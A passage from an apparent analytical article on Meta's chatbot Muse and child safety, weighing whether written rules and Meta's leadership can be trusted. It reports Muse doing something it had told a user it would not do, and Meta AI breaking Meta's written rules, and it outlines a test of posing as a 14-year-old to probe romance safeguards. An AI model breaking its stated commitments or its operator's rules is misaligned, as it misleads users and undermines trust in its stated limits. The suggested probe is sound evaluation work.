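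A written rule also helps only if the model follows it. Muse later did something it had told Vanniall it would not do, much as Meta AI had broken Meta's written rules in 2025. But the two cases involve different models and very different users. Meta may well have trained Muse harder against romance with minors than against role-play as a real adult, because romance with minors would damage the company far more. Researchers could check this fairly easily by telling Muse, from an adult account, that the user is 14 and asking for a romantic scene.

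Critics could also point to Meta's leadership. Zuckerberg still runs the company, and he reportedly wanted looser limits on the chatbots in 2024 and turned down parental controls. This is a reason to ask Meta for evidence instead of assurances, but it doesn't prove that Muse is unsafe for children, because Meta under Zuckerberg also closed its AI characters to teenagers and set Muse's age limit at 18.
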